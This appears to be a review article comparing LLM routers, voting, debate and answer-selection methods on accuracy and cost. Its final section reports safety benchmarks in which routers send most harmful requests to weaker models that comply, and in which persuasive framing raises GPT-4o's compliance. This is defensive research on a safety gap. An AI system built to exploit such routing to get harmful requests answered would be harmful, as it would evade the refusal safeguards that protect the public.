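Adding more models to the pool brought diminishing returns. A small group chosen for high average accuracy had a higher oracle accuracy than a random group of the same size. Someone with room for only a few models can therefore start with those that are most accurate on average, although they may have the same strengths.

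In the flagship pool, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others, including a commercial router, were less accurate than GPT-5. FrugalGPT was among the routers that had trouble saving money without losing accuracy.

The comparison uses the test results to choose both the single-model baseline and the router setting. Choosing the best single model makes the baseline harder to beat, but the routers' figures also come from the best setting. An operator has to choose the setting in advance and may gain less.

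Avengers-Pro, a clustering router, offered the best combinations of accuracy and cost. Several of the benchmark's creators also designed this router, so independent tests are useful. In *The Routing Plateau*, it did about as well as the other leading methods and had no clear cost advantage.

### Different routers, similar scores

*The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 points of one another on average. A nearest-neighbour router had the second-highest average overall. The best routers trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points.

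In the table, a question is hard if at most three models, or at most 30% of a larger pool, answered it correctly. The last column gives the share of the gap between the routers and the oracle that came from hard questions.

| Benchmark | Nearest-neighbour router | Best router | Hard questions | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39 | 80.39 | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.36 | 68.38 | 14.0% | 64.8% |
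| EmbedLLM | 67.16 | 67.51 | 43.2% | 80.7% |
| R2-Bench | 82.08 | 82.12 | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.78 | 86.85 | 8.5% | 53.3% |

Two leading routers could pick different models for as many as 70% of the questions and still have nearly equal scores, because each did better than the other on about the same number of questions. On hard questions, the routers kept favouring the models with the best overall records, even though a wider range of models gave the right answers.

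The researchers increased the training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger embedder and trained it together with the router. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points to 69.38%, still 13.27 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the same data and larger embedder, but without the joint training, also reached 69.38%.

The researchers suspect that the query alone contains too little information, and suggest also giving routers the start of each model's answer. Cascades already use such information. But the failure of 21 methods does not prove that no method could do better, as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out. The paper also warns that there can be a large gap to the oracle even if no rule applied before answering could close it.

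### Routing collapse

*When Routing Collapses* (2026) describes *routing collapse*, in which routers increasingly pick the most expensive model as the operator allows more spending per query, even for questions that a cheaper model answers correctly. A revised version, *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), calls this "strong-model over-selection" and attributes it to a lasting bias toward costly models, combined with the fact that cheaper models are just as good on many questions.

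For example, suppose two models would both answer a question correctly, but the router estimates their chances at 0.80 and 0.81. If the router picks the higher estimate, it will choose the second model even if that model costs ten times as much, as long as the budget allows it. The 0.01 difference might come only from the second model's better overall record.

Lai and colleagues measured the lowest cost at which each router matched the strongest model, as a share of the cost of using that model for every query. On RouterBench, five of seven existing routers did not match it at any budget, and the other two did so only at 97.5% and 99.5% of the cost. This is a strict measure, since all seven routers' scores peaked between 80.3% and 80.6% and some missed the target by less than a tenth of a point.

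The paper's own method, EquiRouter, learns to rank models for each query. In training, models that answer better rank higher, and ties go to the cheaper model. EquiRouter matched the strongest model at 89.1% of the cost, a saving of 10.9% over always using that model. The reported improvement of 8.6% is relative to the next-best router. On the three other benchmarks, the saving over always using the strongest model was between 4.8% and 22.2%.

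Most of this saving remained when Lai and colleagues removed the rule for ties. The cost rose only from 89.1% to 89.3% on RouterBench, and by at most 1.5 points elsewhere. Training the router to rank models seems to have mattered more, since a version that only predicted scores failed to match the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks. In *The Routing Plateau*, EquiRouter scored about the same as the other leading methods, whether or not the measure included cost.

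A router can also end up sending nearly every query to the cheapest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) tested three routers on a pool that included Google's Gemma 4 models, which range from 2 to 31 billion parameters. On a set of general instructions, the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of queries. All three routers picked it nearly every time and so reached about 79.3% accuracy. Changing the information they received about the query made almost no difference.

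The same habit led to much larger losses on knowledge questions. On MMLU, the router answered 54.1% of questions correctly, although at least one model in the pool was right on about 82%. On MedQA, a medical exam, the figures were 39.2% and about 83%. Lucky guesses may inflate the pool figures, because both tests are multiple choice. Even so, the share of correct routing choices is a poor measure when one model is usually the right choice. An operator should also check how often the router picks each model.

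### Noise in the graded answers

Most language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time, independently of each other. If each answers once, at least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%. A router that has to pick a model before seeing any answers can score only 50% on average. The 25-point gap is due to chance, and no router of this kind could close it.

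*How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (2026), which Lee cites, divides the gap between router and oracle into a reproducible advantage of specialists and noise from grading a single answer. Chance can account for most of the gap when the models are very similar. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested five versions of one 7-billion-parameter text-and-image model, trained from different random starting points. Sampling noise reproduced 0.096 of an estimated oracle gap of 0.113, or about 85%.

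Noise appears to matter less when the models differ more. When *The Routing Plateau* graded each of nine different models by the majority of its ten answers, about 93% of the gap remained. This figure probably still overstates what a router could gain, because a model that is right six times out of ten counts as fully correct, but a router that picks it will still be wrong four times out of ten. The calculation also kept the best router's original score instead of regrading it by the new rule.

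Noise in training data can teach a router to pick the wrong model. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) found that when models answered a question again, the apparent best model changed 97.0% of the time on the GPQA science questions and 64.5% of the time on MATH-500. Some of these changes are harmless because the models are equally good, but a router trained on single answers will also learn from wins that happened by chance. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change whether a small model appears good enough to answer it.

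Repeating every answer ten times takes ten times as much computation to produce the training data. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) instead groups similar questions and trains the router on each model's results across the group. It reports clear gains over other routers in mathematics, code and reasoning. The method relies on the same model being good at similar questions, so it could send an unusual question to the wrong model when only one model can answer it.

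Routing works better when the models have clear and predictable specialities. Cakiroglu and colleagues' router recovered about half of the oracle gap in a control experiment designed to have such specialities. Light training on different datasets produced little detectable specialisation and no gain from routing. Anyone planning to fine-tune several copies of a small model should therefore check that the copies have different strengths before building a router for them.

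### What stored answers leave out

Stored answers make comparisons between routers fair, because every router chooses from the same answers, graded the same way. They can show whether a router would have beaten the best single model on the benchmark's questions, and at what price. But *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* recommends retesting both the model pool and the router if users' questions come from a different field.

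A new model has no stored answers, so someone has to run it on the collection and grade its answers before a classifier can learn when to choose it. *Breaking the Tie* lists this work as a limitation of its method. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the stored answers may no longer match what users get.

Prices change too. In the earlier example, if the strong model's price fell from 10 to 5, sending it a query would cost only 4 more, and the threshold should drop from 0.18 to 0.08. Researchers can recalculate costs if they saved the number of tokens in each answer, but comparing list prices alone can be misleading. In the *Auto Routing Benchmark* by LiteLLM, which makes a routing tool, the flagship model's list price was four times that of a mid-priced model, but it cost only 2.7 times as much to use, because the mid-priced model produced 981,308 tokens of hidden reasoning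 and the flagship 581,883.

Most tests also leave out waiting times. *LLMRouterBench* estimated that two models with similar accuracy and cost took 262 and 32 seconds to respond to the same kind of task. These estimates are based on one provider's speeds in January 2026 and will change with its hardware and traffic.

Long conversations are the hardest to replay because each answer affects what comes next. If a cheap model's second reply doesn't address what the customer meant, the customer's third message will differ from the stored one. The problem is worse for agents that act on websites. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) estimated the effect of switching to a stronger option by joining parts of separate stored runs. In real use, the cheap option might already have put the wrong item in a basket or submitted a form, and the stronger one would have to start from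 there.

Routers also learn little from agents that usually fail. Success rates in that study ranged from 2% to 36%, and at 2%, a thousand attempts give a router only about 20 successes. The most useful training tasks, where one option worked and another didn't, also tended to give different results when the researchers ran them again. The researchers expect routing to become easier to learn once agents can complete most of the tasks.

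## Controlled comparisons of voting, discussion and answer selection

An operator who can run every model in a pool on every question doesn't need a router and can use voting, answer selection or discussion instead. The most useful experiments compare several of these methods on the same models and questions, because a method that works well with one pool may do badly with another.

### Three kinds of discussion

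*Debate*, in which models revise their answers after reading one another's, dates from 2023.

In *Mixture-of-Agents* (2024), several models, the proposers, each draft an answer, and another model, the aggregator, reads the drafts and writes a new answer. Builders can stack proposers in several layers, where each layer after the first reads the drafts from the layer before.

In *Multi-agent verification* (2025), some models write candidate solutions and each of the others checks a different aspect, such as the arithmetic or the logic. The system returns the candidate that passes the most checks without changing it, so the co-failure ceiling applies.

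Suppose three models answer 12, 12 and 15, and the right answer is 15. Discussion helps if the first two models can identify the third one's reasoning as better. If they can't, the third may switch to the majority answer, and the group loses the right one.

### The same methods on small and frontier models

*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares all three methods on two groups of three models, using the original code and prompts. The "small" group was Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B and the 46.7-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x7B, so only the Llama model is small by the usual definition. The frontier group was DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems and 196 GPQA questions.

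| Method | Small, MATH | Small, GPQA | Frontier, MATH | Frontier, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 56.8 | 38.8 | 90.4 | 63.6 |
| Debate | 51.6 | 36.9 | 90.8 | 65.6 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 46.2 | 33.3 | 88.8 | 58.6 |
| Multi-agent verification | 48.4 | 35.4 | 91.6 | 64.2 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as gains of up to 2% for the frontier group and losses of up to 5.5% for the small one. Their detailed scores show a larger loss, since Mixture-of-Agents cost the small group 10.6 points on MATH. (Another table in the paper gives it 51.4 on MATH, a loss of 5.4.)

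Mixture-of-Agents also made the frontier group worse on both tests, and that group's loss of 5.0 points on GPQA was close to the small group's 5.5. The contrast between small and frontier models therefore holds only for debate and verification, and even there the frontier gains are too small to rely on, since two points on GPQA is four questions. The small group's losses on MATH are much harder to explain by chance.

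Besides size, the groups differ in how evenly matched their members are. On MATH, the small models scored 56.8, 48.6 and 31.6, while the frontier models scored between 79.8 and 90.4. On GPQA, where each question has four options, Llama scored 23.7, no better than guessing. A discussion may go badly when one of three participants is guessing, however large the models are. Repeating the experiment with three small models of nearly equal accuracy would help separate the effect of size from that of uneven accuracy.

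### Groupthink

Wang and colleagues attribute the small group's losses to *groupthink*, in which models settle on a wrong answer and reinforce it instead of correcting it. They had one language model analyze each of the 242 MATH debates that ended in a wrong answer, and another judge whether groupthink was the main cause. The second model attributed 144 failures (59.5%) to groupthink and 79 to other causes, and could not classify the remaining 19.

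The exact percentage makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The instructions for the analysis included a question about whether the models had converged on a flawed consensus, which invites that diagnosis. The classifier's list of signs also included an early wrong consensus, which can happen even when no model ever had the right answer. Debate solved 258 problems and Gemma alone solved 284, a net difference of 26, so Gemma alone would probably also have failed on many of the 144 problems. A more direct measure would count the debates in which a model gave the right answer and the group then abandoned it.

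Poor prompts could also explain the losses, so the researchers tested this for Mixture-of-Agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten new prompts for the aggregator. These scored between 25.8 and 48.4 on MATH, compared with 46.2 for the original. The researchers then improved the prompt over six rounds, using the test problems. The score peaked at 55.6, still below Gemma's 56.8, and they conclude that the weakness is inherent in discussion between small models. But the improved prompt recovered 9.4 of the 10.6 points lost, so the wording matters, though a builder without access to the test problems would recover less.

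### Picking the most consistent model

SLM-MUX, the method that Wang and colleagues propose instead, involves no discussion.

1. Ask every model the same question *k* times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens.
2. For each model, find its most frequent answer. The share of its *k* answers that match is the model's confidence.
3. Return the answer of the model with the highest confidence.
4. If several models tie, return the answer of the one that scored highest on a separate set of graded questions.

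On one problem about monthly savings, for example, Gemma answered 50 all three times, while Llama and Mixtral each gave three different numbers. SLM-MUX returned 50, which was correct.

The next comparison used the same small group of models and added GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. SLM-MUX used three answers from each model.

| Method | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
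| Best single model, one answer | 56.8 | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Best single model, repeated answers | 58.0 | 42.4 | 86.8 |
| Debate | 51.6 | 36.8 | 80.8 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 51.4 | 33.3 | 81.6 |
| Multi-agent verification | 48.4 | 35.3 | 86.4 |
| SLM-MUX | 61.8 | 42.1 | 87.8 |

The abstract reports improvements of up to 13.4, 8.8 and 7.0 points on the three tests, measured against whichever discussion method did worst. A fairer baseline gives a single model several attempts too and takes its most frequent answer. Against this baseline, SLM-MUX gained 3.8 points on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K, and lost 0.3 on GPQA. On GPQA and GSM8K, most of the benefit came from asking more than once rather than from using several models.

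SLM-MUX did better than pooled voting, which counts all the models' answers together. With two answers per model, its lead was 4.4 to 5.9 points. When each method used its best number of answers, between two and nine, the lead shrank to 0.3 points on MATH, 1.2 on GPQA and 2.2 on GSM8K.

The method assumes that wrong answers scatter, so that a model which doesn't know the answer contradicts itself. Under that assumption, Wang and colleagues show that the chance of picking the model most likely to be right on a question is at least

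1 − 2(K − 1) exp(−Nγ²/2),

where K is the number of models, N is the number of answers from each, and γ is the strongest model's lead over the next one. With three models and a lead of 0.2, this guarantees a 95% chance only from about 220 answers per model. At three answers it guarantees nothing, so the case for using so few rests on the experiments. The assumption is also doubtful for multiple-choice questions, because three wrong options leave little room for answers to scatter.

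### Searching for complementary members

A second model helps only if it is right where the first is wrong and the system can tell which one to believe. Wang and colleagues score each possible group of models, S, by

O(S) = UnionAcc(S) − λ · Contradiction(S).

Union accuracy is another name for oracle accuracy. The contradiction penalty is the share of questions on which one model gives a wrong answer every time while another is right. These questions are hard for SLM-MUX because the wrong model appears fully confident. With λ = 1, the setting used in the experiments, the score counts all of them as wrong.

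Suppose a pair has a union accuracy of 85% and a contradiction rate of 15%, for a score of 70. Adding a third model raises the union accuracy to 90% but also raises the contradiction rate to 25%, so the score falls to 65. The search keeps the pair, even though the trio could in principle answer more questions.

The researchers scored every possible group of models from a pool of five, using 500 questions set aside for the purpose. The ranking was fairly stable, as the same three groups scored highest when the search used only 100 questions.

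According to the paper's introduction, the best two-model systems beat their better member by up to 6.7% on MATH, 5.7% on GPQA and 4.8% on GSM8K. The results table gives 6.4, 4.8 and 5.7 points, so the last two figures seem to have been swapped. These results use whichever number of answers per model gave the highest score. Without that selection, the best pairs gained about 4.5 points on each test. In an appendix check with a stronger single-model baseline, two-model systems gained only 2.1 points on MATH, 2.2 on GPQA and 1.3 on GSM8K, and a system of all five models scored 2.8 points below the best single model on GPQA.

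Most of these pairs include a model with 24 or 27 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B was part of three tests in which both members had fewer than 10 billion:

- with Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, the score rose from 75.5 to 77.7;
- with DeepSeek-Math 7B on MATH-500, it rose from 58.8 to 62.2;
- with Qwen2.5 7B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it rose from 48.5 to 50.6.

Someone with a laptop should therefore expect a gain of two or three points rather than six, and some of that gain probably comes from repeated answers.

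The pairs also compared well with Qwen2.5 72B. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B together reached 49.9 on GPQA, against 44.9 for the larger model. The pair has 51 billion parameters in total, so it needs less memory, but not necessarily less computation. If each member answers three times at similar length, the pair uses about twice as much computation as the larger model does for one answer.

### One question with three possible winners

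*OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) expresses voting, self-consistency and reliance on the best model in a single formula. In an invented example that shows why the choice among them matters, three models each answer the same multiple-choice question five times.

| Model | Answers | Share of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the most accurate overall | B B B A A | B 0.6, A 0.4 |
| 2 | A A A A D | A 0.8, D 0.2 |
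| 3 | C C C C C | C 1.0 |

Pooled voting picks A, which has six of the fifteen answers, ahead of C with five and B with three. Self-consistency picks C, because model 3 answers C every time. Relying on the best single model gives B.

The formula scores every candidate answer *a*, and the highest score wins:

W(a) = α · Aggᵢ[Mᵢₐ rᵢ Pᵢₐ] + (1 − α) · Σᵢ rᵢ Pᵢₐ.

Pᵢₐ is the share of model *i*'s answers that are *a*. Mᵢₐ is 1 if *a* is that model's most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. The remaining parts represent three decisions.

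*Trust* is the weight rᵢ that each model gets. It equals the model's past accuracy raised to the power κ, divided by the sum of this quantity over all models. With κ = 0, all models count equally, and as κ grows, the most accurate model gets nearly all the weight. With κ = 7, a model that is right 80% of the time counts 7.5 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time.

*Aggregation* ("Agg") combines the support from different models. It is either a sum, which adds up the support from all the models that favour an answer, or a maximum, which keeps only the strongest support. If two equally weighted models each favour A with a share of 0.6 and a third favours C with a share of 1.0, the sum picks A and the maximum picks C.

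*Agreement*, set by α, determines which of each model's answers count as support. With α = 1 only its favourite counts, and with α = 0 its other answers count too.

Pooled voting is the case κ = 0, α = 0. In the example, it scores A at 0.40, C at 0.33 and B at 0.20. Self-consistency is the case κ = 0, α = 1 with the maximum, and it scores C at 0.33, A at 0.27 and B at 0.20.

In between, the result depends on the settings. If the three models' past accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and κ = 2, the weights are about 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20. With α = 1, B wins 0.31 to 0.23. With α = 0, model 1's two votes for A also count, and A wins 0.44 to 0.31. The winner changes from A to B as α rises past 0.625.

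### Seven small models on four tests

Zhang and Yao applied the formula to seven models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 8B, DeepSeek-Math 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3.5-mini and Ministral 8B. They stored 50 answers per question from each model, drew 20 of them at random, applied each rule and repeated the draw ten times. Qwen2.5 was the best single model on all four tests. It also answered 20 times, so it had the benefit of repetition too.

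| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.2 | 90.9 | 40.2 | 61.6 |
| Pooled voting | 72.5 | 90.3 | 38.6 | 62.8 |
| Self-consistency (the SLM-MUX rule) | 72.4 | 90.3 | 33.7 | 57.4 |
| Formula with the best settings | 79.4 | 91.7 | 43.3 | 64.0 |
| Oracle accuracy | 85.4 | 97.6 | 78.5 | 84.2 |

The SLM-MUX rule did worse than the best single model on every test. In a related experiment with six models, Zhang and Yao measured how well self-consistency separates right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher self-consistency 82% of the time on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K, but only 52.5% on GPQA, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Support from the other models separated the answers better, at 90%, 95% and 60% on the same three tests. On GPQA, the rule's accuracy fell from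 33.7% with 20 answers per model to 30.3% with 50.

Two differences probably explain much of the conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues. They chose the members, and with well-chosen members the rule beat the best single model here too, by 92.7 to 90.9 on GSM8K and 42.8 to 40.2 on GPQA. They also took only three answers per model in most tests, so ties were common, and SLM-MUX settles ties in favour of the more accurate model. When Zhang and Yao used that tie-break with three models and five answers each, accuracy on GPQA rose from 39.4 to 43.4. Some of SLM-MUX's success may therefore come from choosing the more accurate model's answer when confidence is tied.

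Trust mattered most in the seven-model tests as well. Weighting models by accuracy instead of equally raised the best result from 73.4 to 79.4 on MATH-500 and from 39.1 to 43.3 on GPQA. Switching between sum and maximum, or between favourite answers and all answers, changed the best result by less than a point. On MATH-500 the tuned formula gave the same answer as Qwen alone 99.7% of the time, so the other six models almost never changed the answer.

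### Why three or four models often do better than seven

Oracle accuracy kept rising as Zhang and Yao added models, but the combined system's accuracy usually peaked at three or four models. The group of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-Math scored highest on GSM8K (93.3), and a group of four models scored highest on MMLU-Pro (65.3).

Their six-model experiment on GPQA shows how this happens. Qwen, Phi and Gemma together scored 43.9, with an oracle accuracy of 65.2. Adding the other three models raised the oracle accuracy to 75.8 but lowered the score to 35.9. The added models were sometimes right when the first three were wrong, but more often they added votes for wrong answers.

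The researchers also measured how much each member contributed by removing it from the pool of seven and rerunning the selection. Removing Qwen lowered GPQA accuracy by 5.7 points, and removing Gemma lowered it by 2.2. Removing Phi raised it by 0.7, although 48% of Phi's answers had matched the ones the system chose. On MMLU-Pro, removing Phi lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. A builder therefore can't judge a member by how often it agrees with the final answer, and a member that helps in one field may hurt in another.

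The peak at three or four models comes partly from how the search works. Seven models form 35 groups of three and 35 of four but only one group of seven, so the smaller sizes have many more chances to produce a high score by luck. To check for this in the six-model experiment, Zhang and Yao chose the group on half of the GPQA questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The chosen small groups averaged 41.5, compared with 36.4 for all six models under the same rule and 38.8 for the best single model. The advantage over the full pool therefore held on questions that weren't used to choose the groups, and smaller groups also take less computation.

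### Settings tuned on the test questions

The formula's headline scores have the same weakness. For each test, Zhang and Yao tried 800 combinations of κ, α and aggregation and reported the best one, choosing and scoring it on the same questions. As a check, they also chose the settings on some of the questions and scored them on the rest. The table gives gains over the best single model in percentage points.

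| Test | All seven, tuned on the same questions | All seven, new questions | Group picked from a shortlist, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | +0.8 | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| GPQA | +3.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | +2.4 | +1.5 | +2.2 |

Most of the gain on GPQA disappears on new questions. The set has only 198 questions, so some settings can easily score well on it by chance. More of the gain remains on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, especially with a smaller group. If the researchers drew up the shortlist after seeing results on the same questions, even the last column slightly overstates the gains.

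These gains are small for running three to seven models 20 times each. They are also specific to this pool, in which one model was the most accurate on every test. A pool of models with more similar scores might improve more.

### How much of the GPQA gap is luck

On GPQA, the seven models had an oracle accuracy of 78.5%, but the tuned formula reached only 43.3%. Given this 35-point gap, the models appear to have a lot of knowledge that a better selector could use.

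Guessing alone could produce the observed share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. If seven models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75⁷, or 13%. At least one would therefore be right on 87% of questions, which is higher than the share for the real models.

The models do better than chance, so suppose that all seven always answer the same 20% of the questions correctly and guess independently on the rest. Each then scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%, about the same as Qwen. The oracle accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.87 = 89%, a gap of 49 points. No selector could close any of that gap, because the models differ only in their random guesses. A 35-point gap is therefore not evidence that the real models have complementary knowledge.

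The calculation doesn't prove that they lack it either. Real models share many wrong answers, which reduces the number of correct guesses, and some of their different right answers may come from different knowledge. Asking each model repeatedly wouldn't settle this, because a model without the relevant knowledge may still choose the same option every time and sometimes be right. Shuffling the options, or removing them where the question still makes sense, would be a better test.

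Luck explains less on the other tests. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so seven models guessing at random would include the right answer on only 52% of them. If the models all knew the answers to the same 57% of questions and guessed on the rest, each would score about Qwen's 61.6%, and the oracle accuracy would be about 80%, a little below the 84.2% measured. MATH-500 and GSM8K have no options to guess from, so the gap there between the tuned formula and the oracle, about six points, is a more realistic estimate of what a better selector could gain.

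### One strong model or several different ones

If much of the benefit comes from repeated answers, several answers from one good model might work as well as answers from different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* with Self-MoA, in which the aggregator reads several drafts from the best model instead of drafts from different ones. Self-MoA did 6.6% better than the mixed version on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses to open-ended instructions, and 3.8% better on average across other tests, including MMLU and MATH.

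Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Using different models makes the drafts more varied, but adding weaker models lowers their average quality, and the aggregator's output depends heavily on that quality. They also identify cases where mixing helps. Their sequential version, which reads the drafts over several rounds, works as well as reading them all at once, so it could suit small models that can process only a limited amount of text.

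Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argues that the value of variety depends on what the system does with the drafts. His model of the problem has three quantities: the average quality of the drafts, M, the average quality of the best draft for each task, O, and the quality of the strongest single model, μ. A selector of skill *s*, between 0 (random choice) and 1 (perfect choice), gets an expected quality of sO + (1 − s)M. A mixed team beats the strongest model only if *s* exceeds

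s* = (μ − M)/(O − M).

If three models have average qualities of 80, 70 and 60, and the best draft for each task averages 90, the threshold is (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5. A selector with a skill of 0.4 gets 78, so the operator would do better to use the strongest model, which averages 80, for every task.

He tested the idea with large commercial models on 42 tasks in seven categories. In the voting condition, the three models voted on one another's drafts. In the synthesis condition, a separate model blended the drafts, as in Mixture-of-Agents. In the other conditions, a panel of three judge models picked one draft. The table gives each system's win rate against a single model's answer, where 50% means no difference.

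| Team | How the system produced its answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, two other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong, different models | Judges pick a draft | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Two strong models and a weaker one | Judges pick a draft | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Three copies of one strong model | Judges pick a draft | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Three strong, different models | Majority vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
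| Three strong, different models | Synthesis | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The second set of judges matters because the original panel had also picked the drafts, and judges are likely to favour answers they have already chosen. Under the second set, selection's lead over synthesis shrank from 63 points to 30. Selection still won and synthesis still lost to a single model, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The high score of the team with a weaker member is only a reason for further research, since Maryanskyy had not planned that comparison in advance.

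His model assumes that drafts from a single language model are so alike that a selector has nothing to choose between. That fits his three copies, whose outputs the second set of judges could not tell apart. It doesn't fit Zhang and Yao's mathematics tests, where Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.5 with two answers to 79.2 with twenty. His model also treats synthesis as no better than picking a draft at random, which seems inconsistent with the gains from Self-MoA. Synthesis may work well when all the drafts are good and badly when the aggregator has to reconcile different ones.

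### Text with no single right answer

Voting and self-consistency both need definite answers that can be counted. Open-ended text has no such answers, and variation in it is not a sign of error, since five different opening lines for a speech may all be good.

Wang and colleagues adapted SLM-MUX to code by measuring how similar a model's programs are instead of counting matching answers. Each model writes five programs, and its confidence is the share of them in the largest group with similar embeddings. Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B together solved 93.9% of the 164 HumanEval problems, against 89.3% for the better model alone, a gain of seven or eight problems.

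Code is a favourable case, because programs that do the same job often look alike and the researchers could run each one to see if it worked. In ordinary prose, similar wording can hide an important difference. For example, two summaries of a patient's record that differ only in a dose would have nearly the same embedding.

Alternatively, a model can judge the texts, as in Maryanskyy's study, but his judges were mostly large commercial models. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to judge how consistent a set of programs was, its verdicts matched correctness less closely than the embeddings did. Zhang and Yao limited their study to answers that a program can extract and compare, and left open-ended text for future work.

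Neither small-model study tested whether small models can pick the best of several letters or summaries, and neither covered agents that use tools over many steps. Their gains of a few points on mathematics and exam questions therefore don't show how well a combined system would do such work. An operator who wants a combined system for letters should first have people compare its output with several drafts from the best single model in a blind test.

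## Safety benchmarks of routers

Benchmarks of routing and voting mostly measure accuracy. But whether a routed system refuses a harmful request depends on which model receives it, and the usual training on quality and cost does not prepare a router to choose the model most likely to refuse.

Suppose a strong member complies with 2% of harmful requests and a cheap one with 40%. If the router sends 30% of harmful requests to the strong member and the rest to the cheap one, the system complies with about 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 40% = 28.6% of them. A safety test of the strong member alone would have measured 2%.

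### Where routers send harmful requests

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, April 2025) introduced the DSC (diverse, simple, and categorized) benchmark. It covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, private information and harmful requests. Many of the coding, mathematics and translation tasks are deliberately easy, so a router that judged difficulty would send them to the cheap model.

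The researchers tested five routers. Three were preference-trained RouteLLM routers that chose between GPT-4o and a small open model, either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. The other two were commercial Amazon Bedrock routers. One chose between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of queries that each router sent to its stronger model.

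| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple arithmetic | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100 | 100 | 98 | 45 | 8 |
| RouteLLM, language model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 70 | 10 |

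The router based on BERT, a small text classifier, sent 75% to 100% of the queries in each coding and mathematics set, including trivial ones, to the strongest model, but only 8% of the harmful requests. The matrix-factorisation router, which learns a list of numbers for each model and compares it with the query's list, sent 4% of the harmful requests to the strongest model. Bedrock's Llama router, by contrast, sent most harmful requests to its larger model. That model isn't necessarily more careful, and the researchers measured compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral 7B.

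Mistral 7B complied with all 50 plainly worded harmful requests, and GPT-4o with none. If the matrix-factorisation router sends 96% of such requests to Mistral, the system complies with about 96% of them, compared with about 50% if a coin toss chose the model. With only 50 requests tested, GPT-4o's true compliance rate could be as high as 7%, but the difference between the models would still be large. GPT-4o also complied with 60% of the same requests when they came with persuasive arguments. Newer small models may refuse far more often than Mistral 7B, so this pair is probably an extreme case.

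Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*RerouteGuard*, 2026) measured a smaller but still large gap between two models on 250 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. GPT-4o complied with 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral 8x7B with 76%. They set the router's threshold so that each model received half of the prompts. With the matrix-factorisation router, the system complied with 42.8%, almost exactly the average of the two models' rates (43.2%). The router was therefore little better than random assignment at sending each prompt to the model that would refuse it.

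In their data, the matrix-factorisation router gave harmful prompts the lowest median score, which is why an ordinary threshold sends many of them to the weak model. The score estimates the strong model's chance of giving the better answer, and its median was 0.262 on arithmetic word problems, 0.245 on exam questions, 0.160 on open-ended questions and 0.103 on harmful prompts. An operator who set the threshold at 0.160, to divide open-ended questions equally, would send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. Lowering it to 0.103 would send half of them to the strong model, but also more of the harmless questions, which would raise costs. The BERT router also scored harmful queries below ordinary ones, but two other routers did not clearly do so.

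The low scores may come from the preference data. Kassem and colleagues examined 48 harmful prompts that a router had sent to the weak model and found that 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data. People comparing two chatbots may prefer an answer to a refusal, and a router trained on those preferences could learn to send harmful prompts to the model that complies. But they also report that the training examples resembling harmful prompts mostly favoured the strong model, which contradicts this explanation, and they offer no tested remedy.

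### Training a router to avoid harm

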